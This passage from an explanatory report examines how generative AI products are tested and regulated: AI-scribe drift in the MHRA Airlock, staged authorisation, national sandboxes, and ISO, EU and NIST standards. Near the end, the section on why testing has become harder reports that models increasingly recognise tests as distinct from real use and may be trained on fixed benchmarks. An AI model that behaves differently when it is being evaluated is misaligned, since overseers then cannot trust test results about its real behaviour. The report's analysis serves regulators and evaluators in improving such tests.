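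The 30% in the second row is probably a misprint. If correct, it would be a counterexample, since it would suggest that the Context Guardrail cut drift by nine percentage points by itself. For a yes-or-no measure with share p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A share of 30% would give 0.46, but TORTUS reports 0.49, which fits a share of roughly 38% to 43%. In all the other rows, the two figures agree to within rounding. A nine-point fall would also be surprising because the safeguard acts only on text in the box. If 15% of consultations have such text and 39% of those drift, preventing drift in all of them would lower the overall share by about six points.

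Even the offline result is less favourable to the Context Guardrail than it looks. In TORTUS's statistical model, the guardrail added almost no benefit when the Shell was on, because the Shell removed much of the same content. The guardrail may still be worth having against a rare but deliberate attack. The shadow runs could hardly test this, because the analysis of drift included only 87 consultations with typed text.

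The experts who advise the Airlock concluded that manufacturers who rely on artificial attacks may prepare for rare conditions and overlook the variety that occurs in practice. The offline tests in this case lacked much of that variety. Infections dominated the simulated consultations, whereas cardiovascular problems were the most common in real ones, followed by mental health. Some of the offline material consisted only of transcripts, so it could not reveal problems caused by background noise or several people talking at once.

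#### How serious the remaining drift is

With both safeguards on, the real notes had a precision of 0.989, meaning that 98.9% of passages had support in the consultation or in the clinician's typed text. This can be consistent with drift in one note out of five because a note contains many passages. If a note has 20 passages and errors fall at random, the chance of at least one unsupported passage is 1 − 0.989²⁰, or about 20%.

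The same arithmetic suggests that the judge treated nearly every unsupported passage as drift. Without safeguards, 3.0% of passages in real notes lacked support and 2.9% counted as drift. With both safeguards on, 1.1% lacked support and 1.2% counted as drift. The drift rate can be the higher of the two because TORTUS measured precision on 1,745 consultations and drift on 580. The judge's third question, about any other effect on clinical decisions, is broad enough to cover almost anything in a medical note. One of TORTUS's examples of drift is standard advice to seek help if symptoms get worse, which the clinician had not given.

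The 20% figure is therefore better evidence of invented content than of a scribe turning into a diagnostic tool. An invented line about asbestos exposure, another of TORTUS's examples, could mislead the next doctor, but the introduction to the case studies treats invented content as a safety fault for the manufacturer to control. It reserves a change of risk class mainly for functions that the manufacturer designs on purpose. TORTUS concluded that the drift could move its product into Class IIa. The introduction's reading seems more workable, because under TORTUS's reading any unreliable scribe would count as a diagnostic device because of its errors.

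The study also left out omissions, so a note that fails to mention a penicillin allergy could still get a perfect score.

Publishing these results was less of a sacrifice for TORTUS than it seemed. By June 2026, the company was describing its product as a Class IIa device, and in August it was telling hospitals that this class was the clearest standard to ask for when buying a scribe. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the company now benefits if buyers worry about drift in its competitors' products.

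### Reviewers who trust the product too much

Delegates at the February workshops worried that clinicians may review a product's output less carefully when it is nearly always right. A clinician who has read two hundred accurate notes may only glance at the next one. The MHRA concluded that manufacturers should monitor whether human review still works, rather than treat it as a fixed safeguard.

A more accurate product can lead to worse records if its users check its output much less carefully. Suppose that 3% of passages are unsupported and clinicians catch 80% of them. Then 600 unsupported passages reach the records for every 100,000 generated. If a better version lowers the rate to 1.1% but clinicians catch only 40%, 660 reach the records.

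Nobody measured how much clinicians relaxed their review of draft notes in the Airlock. Workshop participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each note and how much of it they change. Both are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a quick review with no edits could mean that the note was accurate or that the clinician did not check it carefully. A better check would be to put known errors into a small sample of draft notes, count how many the clinicians find, and correct the rest before anyone saves the notes.

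Comparison with unaided clinicians also matters. Some of the Airlock's advisers wanted fewer than one transcription error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee better than 99% accuracy either. The advisers and workshop participants preferred a measure that combines the frequency of errors with their severity. That seems right, since a wrong dose lowers precision only as much as a wrong former occupation does.

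### Staged authorisation

The Airlock's tests stop before a product affects a patient. In September 2026, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, proposed that new AI models go into use under close supervision and tight limits. A model would get fuller authorisation only after showing that it was safe and worked well in practice. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this arrangement to the L-plates on a learner driver's car.

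HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first users could be hospitals or clinics that have shown they are ready for AI. They would apply extra risk controls and collect the evidence for full authorisation. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and a wider role for regulatory sandboxes.

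For the symptom chatbot, staged authorisation might look like this:

| Stage | Who sees the advice | What the health service learns |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nobody outside the test team | Whether the advice matches the nurses' on real cases |
| Nurse approval | A nurse, who can change it before the patient reads it | Whether the chatbot asks useful questions, and how often nurses step in |
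| Limited release | Patients in one area, while nurses are on duty | What patients do next |
| Full release | All patients | Whether rare failures occur |

As with pass marks, the health service and the regulator would need to agree on the conditions for moving up a stage before the first stage began. They would also need a condition for moving back down, such as the supplier replacing the underlying model.

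Small trial stages cannot rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, 1,000 supervised conversations without a dangerous error would be compatible with an error rate as high as about one in 330. The argument for stages is that fewer people are exposed while the error rate is unknown, and someone is nearby to help.

The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to introduce and monitor AI at the scale needed. Supervision takes staff time, and health services often want chatbots because they are short of staff.

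### Utah, South Korea and the European Union

Some governments already let companies try products with real people under special terms. A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies, which relax state rules or reduce penalties for a limited time. In return, the companies accept conditions and report to the office. An early agreement covered ElizaChat, a mental-health chatbot for teenagers.

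Utah's best-known medical pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. The system gains authorisation in stages. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

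If all 250 renewals in a class were correct, an error rate of up to 1.2% would still be plausible. That may be tolerable for a medicine that patients have taken safely for years, but less so for one that needs regular blood tests. Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is weak support for the pilot, because the company did its own comparison and urgent care is a different task. In a renewal, the danger is often something that has changed since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine. To judge the pilot on its results, Utah would need to compare both approvals and later health between its patients and similar patients whose doctors handled the renewal.

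South Korea has run a large sandbox scheme since 2019. A company can ask whether any rule forbids its product, get temporary permission if no suitable standard exists, or get an exemption to test something the rules prohibit. Exemptions last up to two years, and the authorities can renew them. Companies must carry liability insurance.

Delivery robots are a good example, although most did not use generative models. Traffic law treated the robots as vehicles, which kept them off pavements. Companies such as Robotis and Neubility got exemptions to test them there, at first with a person walking beside each robot. The trials helped bring about a permanent change to the law in late 2023, which let robots with a safety certificate use pavements without individual exemptions.

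The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. The deadline has moved from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, but it remains liable for any damage to other people. The authority can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

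The European scheme offers something close to what techUK's members want from the Airlock. When a company leaves the scheme, the authority writes an exit report, and the bodies that later assess the product must take the report into account favourably. This is a useful incentive, but it makes the quality of supervision more important, because a favourable report after a short trial with few users could make a later assessor less careful.

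| Scheme | Main purpose | Can the product affect real people? | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock, phase 2 | Finding gaps in the rules | No | A case study and regulatory advice |
| UK staged authorisation (proposed) | Gathering evidence in use | Yes, under supervision | Fuller authorisation if the evidence is good |
| Utah | Trying a product under relaxed rules | Yes | Temporary relief from some rules or penalties |
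| South Korea | Trying a product that rules forbid or ignore | Yes | A temporary permit or exemption |
| EU national sandboxes | Helping companies comply with the AI Act | Yes, if the plan allows it | An exit report and protection from some fines |

The US SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, has a similar name but a different aim. The bill would let AI companies ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify federal rules that hold back their products. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten, which is very long for an experiment. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they would reduce them, and the office would report to Congress, so the scheme would produce some information. But it is designed to relieve companies of rules they want removed, rather than to answer open questions about their products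 as a trial meant to gather evidence would.

### What critics and supporters say

Regulatory sandboxes reach few companies. The AI Airlock took seven of 51 applicants, or 14%. If later groups were the same size, the new budget would come to about £170,000 per product each year, so the MHRA could not supervise every medical AI product this way. However, the MHRA had advertised only up to four places for phase 2, and it publishes detailed reports that companies outside the programme can use. For example, TORTUS's method of running several versions on the same consultations would work for any AI scribe. Products in a sandbox are also a poor sample of the market, because their makers volunteered for close scrutiny by a regulator.

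The objection to exemptions is more serious. A rule that requires a doctor to approve a prescription may be slow, but it protects people, and a company seeking an exemption has an obvious reason to call it outdated. Supporters answer that some rules were written for older technology and that a supervised trial is safer than an unsupervised launch. The argument about safety is persuasive only if the product would have been launched anyway. In Utah, Doctronic could not lawfully have renewed prescriptions this way without the agreement, so its trial should be compared with renewal by a doctor, or with a patient running out of medicine because no appointment is available.

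This objection is weak when applied to the Airlock's phase 2, which examined existing rules and kept test outputs away from care. James Pound, a director at the MHRA, says the programme uncovers regulatory problems early and helps companies bring safe products to patients faster. TORTUS's chief executive, Dom Pimenta, praises it for teaching companies and regulators about each other's work. Both have a stake in the programme, but their claims about learning fit what happened in phase 2. The phase 2 reports do not test whether products reached patients faster.

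Trials can also affect people who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians sharing a pavement with an experimental robot, who cannot opt out as easily as a patient can refuse an AI renewal. The AI Act requires informed consent from participants in many real-world tests outside sandboxes, but bystanders may not count as participants. Insurance, as in South Korea, pays for injuries but does not prevent them. Physical limits such as low speed and a human attendant protect bystanders better than a consent form does, and the warehouse company could apply both on its own site before asking to test in public.

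Shadow mode raises a milder version of the same problem. It exposes patients to no new treatment, but it uses their consultations for a purpose they may not expect. TORTUS reduced this concern by not keeping the data. As a result, outsiders cannot check the judge's decisions against the original notes.

The most common complaint from Airlock participants was that lessons do not become rules quickly enough. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated phase 2, found strong satisfaction with the programme but a persistent demand for clearer guidance. Technical experts thought tests needed six to twelve months, and some participants found the workshops too theoretical. The evaluation mostly collected opinions, so it cannot show whether any product became safer.

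Sandboxes sometimes lead to rule changes. Utah passed a law on mental-health chatbots in 2025, after its AI office worked on the subject, and South Korea adopted a permanent rule for its robots. Spain, which started an AI sandbox well before the European deadline, published practical guides based on it. In Britain, the Airlock contributed evidence to the National Commission, and the government has promised to act on the Commission's recommendations.

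Regulation does not always follow test results. After TORTUS found invented content in many of its notes, the MHRA issued guidance on ambient scribes. HTN reports that products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under the current framework. The MHRA advises users of these products to consider for themselves what they need to use them safely. This is a defensible reading of a law based on intended purpose, but it leaves hospitals to check for the kind of errors that TORTUS needed a purpose-built shadow system to measure.

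## Why there is no standard method, and what has been standardised so far

A hospital that has to check an AI scribe itself will probably look for a standard to follow, and many exist. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run the main international committee on AI standards. In July 2026 the committee had 44 published standards and 48 in preparation, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

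The documents on risk mostly prescribe a process, covering who should assess an application, when, and what to write down. They leave each organisation to choose the test, the number of prompts and the pass mark.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI work | How to test a product |
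| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published 2023 | The steps of risk management | Tests and acceptable risk |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Published May 2025 | How to carry out and record an impact assessment | Which impacts are acceptable |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Committee draft | Objectives and sources of risk for generative AI | Measures and pass marks |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Early draft | Ways to test applications that turn text into text | Robots, images and sound |
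| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Published 2024 | A list of risks and suggested actions | Tests and pass marks |
| Shared benchmarks | In use | Prompts and grading | Whether a grade is good enough for a particular use |

### What the documents contain

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known of these because auditors can certify an organisation against it. The certificate covers how the organisation works, such as whether it has assigned responsibilities and reviews its risks, but not how its products behave.

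ISO's *AI system impact assessment* (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42005 as guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups or society, and recommends repeating the assessment from design until after release. Repeating it could help a health service notice that its symptom chatbot has changed, but would not settle how many missed heart attacks are too many.

TS 25568, the guidance on generative AI risks, is unfinished. The committee's study and ballot began on 8 May 2026, according to ISS's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026), a page from Serbia's standards institute, and ISO still lists the guidance at that stage. An early version, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, has eight objectives, such as fairness, privacy and human autonomy, and organisations are to judge the likelihood and consequences of failing each one. Some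 objectives would be very hard to test. For example, content must be "truthful and correct" and match "mainstream social values", but the draft includes no measure for either.

That version also treats testing as a source of risk that is unchanged from conventional AI, although its introduction lists greater randomness among the new features of generative AI. This looks like a mistake, because randomness changes how many times a tester must repeat a prompt. The committee may have corrected it since.

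TS 42119-8 would come closest to a standard test. According to ISO's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, it will cover red-teaming, documentation and the analysis of results. A working group has prepared a draft, but the project is at an early stage.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary Generative AI Profile in 2024, which names 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. NIST has since turned to measurement, and invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about running benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as the draft is titled, states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

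Governments' AI institutes have also agreed on some practices, but a July 2026 document from their international network, NAAIMES (2026), excludes red-teaming, testing agents, designing new evaluations and interpreting results. These are most of the things the health service and the warehouse company need help with.

Shared benchmarks let different testers ask the same questions, but they don't specify which grade a particular application, such as a symptom chatbot, needs before deployment. One benchmark for chatbots has prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and bad health advice, and grades each product on five levels from "Poor" to "Excellent".

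### How the European standards came late

The EU depends on standards more than most governments do. The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk applications in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. A company may comply in some other way, but then it gives up the presumption of compliance and has to persuade the authorities that it meets the requirements.

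A harmonised standard normally goes through five steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on particular subjects. European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten for the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies collect comments and vote on it, a stage known as the enquiry.
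4. They hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the presumption apply.

The standards were due by August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk rules were to apply, but were delayed to 2026, as Adam Leon Smith explains in a newsletter on AI.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to develop standards faster. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they may skip the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry goes well, in which case comments from the enquiry go into the next version. This saves time, but a fault found during the enquiry could remain in the first version, which companies will build their procedures around. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

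In November 2025 the Commission also proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have delayed the high-risk rules until standards and other support were ready, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The final law sets fixed dates instead. According to the law firm Cooley, these are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, 12 months later than planned. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason for the change, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

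The new dates give companies a reason to release applications early. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), once the rules for listed uses take effect, they will cover an application already on the market only if its maker substantially modifies it. A private company could launch a symptom chatbot in November 2027 and stay outside those rules as long as it made no such change, though medical device law might still apply. Applications for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

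For the warehouse robot, the Omnibus changed the rules as well as the date. It moved the EU's machinery law to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery law. This answers one of the company's earlier questions about classification, but the company does not yet know what those requirements will be.

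### Where the drafts stand

One harmonised standard, EN 18286, is ready. It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its harmonised status took effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers the organisation, not the behaviour of any one product.

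The standard on risk management matters more for pre-release testing. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that a draft was finished in December 2025 and sent to the Commission. The enquiry opened in May 2026. Finland's comment period ended on 9 July. Germany's, on a bilingual version, did not end until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

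Under CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), a provider (roughly, the company that puts its name on the application) starts from the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then applies controls in a set order of preference. In product safety, the usual order is to design the hazard out, then add protection, then warn people. The warehouse company would consider slowing the arm before putting up a fence, and putting up a fence before posting a sign. Finally, the provider evaluates the remaining risks, individually and together, and keeps monitoring the application after release.

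The draft has a chapter on testing, with sections on test plans, trials in real conditions and reporting. It requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so one health service could accept one dangerous error in 1,000 conversations and another only one in 10,000, and both might comply. The choice of criteria is still limited because providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. An annex covers the evidence behind the criteria.

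The European draft is better than ISO/IEC 23894 in one respect, because it excludes risks to the organisation and deals only with health, safety and fundamental rights. The ISO guidance builds on a general risk management standard that defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, so a team could follow it and focus mostly on the organisation's own risks, such as lawsuits. This difference may be why the EU needed its own document, even though Europe had already adopted the ISO guidance in 2024 (DIN, *Leitlinien für Risikomanagement*, 2025).

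CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the final risk management standard on 30 March 2027. The quality management standard took legal effect about eleven weeks after its announcement. With the same delay, the risk management standard would take legal effect in mid-June 2027, and companies would have less than six months to adapt before December. The risk management standard also depends on an unfinished standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, which the committee has since split into three. Drafts on bias, data quality and cybersecurity were still in preparation in July.

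CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case the standards miss the 2027 deadline. The guidance would help companies plan, but it would not give them the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

Openness is also in dispute. The EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November). Her request is reasonable because the drafts have legal consequences and outsiders often have to pay to read them. The German version of the risk management draft costs at least €173.40.

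### Harm and fairness depend on the setting

There is no standard method partly because the standards committees are running late. But even with more time, they could not set one error rate that would be acceptable both for describing a sofa and for warning about chest pain. For this reason, the European draft ties its criteria to the intended purpose, and Singapore's Starter Kit sets no universal baseline.

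Fairness is harder still, because reasonable measures of it can conflict within a single application. Suppose the symptom chatbot serves two groups of 1,000 patients each, and 200 patients in group A and 100 in group B need emergency care. In both groups, the chatbot catches 90% of the emergencies and sends 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily, so it treats the groups equally by those two measures.

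However, its advice to go to hospital is much less reliable for group B. Of the 260 patients it sends to hospital from group A, 180 (69%) have real emergencies, compared with 90 of 180 (50%) from group B. To make the advice equally reliable for both groups while still catching 90% of emergencies, the health service would have to cut the share of group B's non-emergency patients sent to hospital to 4.4%, and the groups would then have different rates of unnecessary referrals.

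Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

f = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

Here p is the share of patients who need emergency care, s the share of emergencies the chatbot catches, v the share of its referrals that are correct, and f the share of other patients it refers unnecessarily. If p differs between two groups, then s, v and f cannot all be the same for both groups unless the chatbot makes no unnecessary referrals or catches no emergencies.

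A standard could still choose one measure, but it would not suit every application. For triage, equal detection of emergencies seems the most important, because a missed emergency is usually worse than a wasted trip. None of the three measures makes sense for the marketing-copy assistant, whose fairness depends on how it portrays people. ISO's early draft puts several ideas under "fairness", including diverse training data, unbiased content and fair access to the technology's benefits. An organisation could do well on one of these and badly on the others.

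### Outputs vary and models change

Standard tests work best when a product gives the same result each time and its maker rarely changes it. Generative applications do neither.

Two laboratories could run the same test, get the same score and report very different margins of error, because a benchmark score can describe either performance on the test questions alone or expected performance on similar questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 180 of 200 questions safely and always fails on the same 20. Its score on those 200 questions is exactly 90%, with no margin of error. As an estimate of how it would handle similar questions, 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

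Statisticians can deal with much of this. NIST analysed results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in question difficulty. This method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A standard could require such an analysis, or at least a statement of what the margin of error covers, but neither would make the benchmark's questions more like those real patients ask.

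Updates are a more practical problem. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, warns that an update to a hosted model can make an application fail or become insecure even if it passed its tests with the previous version. Its controls require formal red-teaming and a quality review before a new model goes into production. These checks are sensible but take a lot of work. If the health service repeated its 500 hours of hand grading after each of four updates a year, it would need 2,000 hours, more than one person's working year.

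Testing has probably become harder in other ways too. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described most tests as spot checks that could miss dangers. The 2026 edition adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. If a standard fixes a test for years, developers have time to train models on it, deliberately or not, and models may also recognise it more easily.

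### Responsibility is split

ISO began its draft on generative AI risks partly because no standard defined who was responsible for what. The proposal, as published by the British standards body BSI, warns against making organisations responsible for stages they cannot control. In the early draft's example, a model maker can do little about individual malicious users it never sees, so the company running the service has to help manage them.

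A health service that commissions a chatbot and releases it under its own name is the provider under EU law and has to manage the risks. But only the model's maker knows what the training data contained, which safety tests the model failed, and when the next version will arrive. The maker does not know when the local ambulance service wants patients to call, so neither organisation could carry out a complete standard assessment alone.

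This cause looks easier to remove than the conflict between measures of fairness. A standard could list what a model maker must give its customers, such as test results, known weaknesses and update notices, and what customers must report back. Model makers may object that some of this information would help attackers or competitors, though this objection hardly applies to update notices.

### What assessment costs, and why few results are public

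Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act vary widely. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost a provider €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The supporting study, by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and partners, put the cost of the requirements at about €29,000, or 17% of the system's price, for a company not already doing any of the required work. Setting up a quality management system from scratch would add €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would add about €71,000 a year.

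The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, reached much higher totals that year in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* It estimated costs of up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system and €31 billion for the European economy over five years. The company figure is about the cost of the most expensive new quality system plus its first year of maintenance.

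CEPS researchers objected that the €31 billion estimate applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk. Correcting for this alone would reduce the estimate to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. The estimate per company is more defensible, but only for a company that has no quality system and cannot spread the cost over several products.

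All these figures predate ChatGPT and the final Act, and they probably understate the cost of testing a generative application for rare failures. Grading 30,000 answers by hand once would cost €30,000 at an assumed €60 an hour, about as much as the CEPS study's figure for all the requirements together. The retailer would pay almost none of this, because its assistant is not high-risk.

Companies that pay for tests seldom publish the results, so standards committees have little evidence about which methods find the most faults. Singapore's Assurance Pilot deliberately collected no results. The most useful study would assess one application under several frameworks and compare the conclusions, but researchers have mostly compared the frameworks' texts. NIST, for instance, has published "crosswalks" that match parts of its framework to ISO standards, but similar headings are weak evidence that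 teams using different frameworks would make the same decision about a product.

### One method for everyone

Singapore has pushed hardest for a common method. It proposed TS 42119-8 to make benchmark and red-teaming results reproducible and comparable, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a related NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle images and text.

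Buyers would gain most from a standard method, because they could compare products and a weak team could not choose easy questions. But the standard would have to specify both the questions and the software around the model. Otherwise, laboratories could get results as different as Singapore's and South Korea's in their joint exercise.

A common test would work well for detecting offensive language from the marketing-copy assistant but would be useless for checking prices, which depend on the retailer's product sheets. It could expose gross medical errors by the symptom chatbot, but its questions would not cover the local emergency number or patients who leave out a symptom. The proposed standard does not cover the robot, because the robot produces movements.

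### Standards for each sector

Banking is one sector with its own approach. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, for models such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The regulators expected banks to keep a list of their models, have people who did not build a model challenge it, and compare the models' predictions with what happened.

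This works for loans because the bank eventually learns who repaid. A health service may never learn whether a patient it told to stay at home was seriously ill, unless it calls patients afterwards as the Kenyan clinics did. The banking guidance also set no universal pass mark and left much of the judgement to each bank, even though the sector had experienced supervisors.

EU legislators took the sector approach when they moved machinery out of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request technical standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that a manufacturer can follow one set.

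Using existing sector standards works best for the warehouse robot. Machinery engineers already know how to measure stopping distances and design barriers, though they have less experience with models that misunderstand an instruction such as "clear aisle four". Medical standards would suit the symptom chatbot, unless its maker markets it as a wellness product. Sector standards are harder to apply to the marketing-copy assistant, which has no obvious sector, and to a general-purpose chatbot, which can be used in all of them.

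### A common process with local tests

NIST's latest proposal standardises the process but leaves the tests to each organisation. Its draft TEVV-Athlon framework (test, evaluation, verification and validation) gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests" (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). The European risk management draft is broadly similar in this respect.

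All three applications can use such a process, because each organisation picks the tests that suit its product. But a careless company can complete every step with fifty easy prompts and a low pass mark.

A common test report would make that much harder to hide. It could state which version of the model the team tested, where the prompts came from, how many were distinct, how often people disagreed with the LLM judge, and when the team set the pass mark. The retailer's report might fit on a page. The robot's would include results with and without the emergency stop. Readers could not use these reports to rank a chatbot against a robot, but they could see that one symptom chatbot was tested on 50 prompts and another on 30,000. NIST (2026) has invited comments on its draft from people who read evaluation reports, including procurement specialists, and they are well placed to say what such a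 report should contain.

The report should not be the only safeguard where a failure could kill someone. Medical and machinery regulators could set minimum tests for a few severe harms, such as a missed heart attack or a machine hitting a worker, and leave the rest to the organisation. Assessments would be somewhat less comparable than under a single standard method, but experts would not first have to agree on one measure of fairness or one acceptable error rate.
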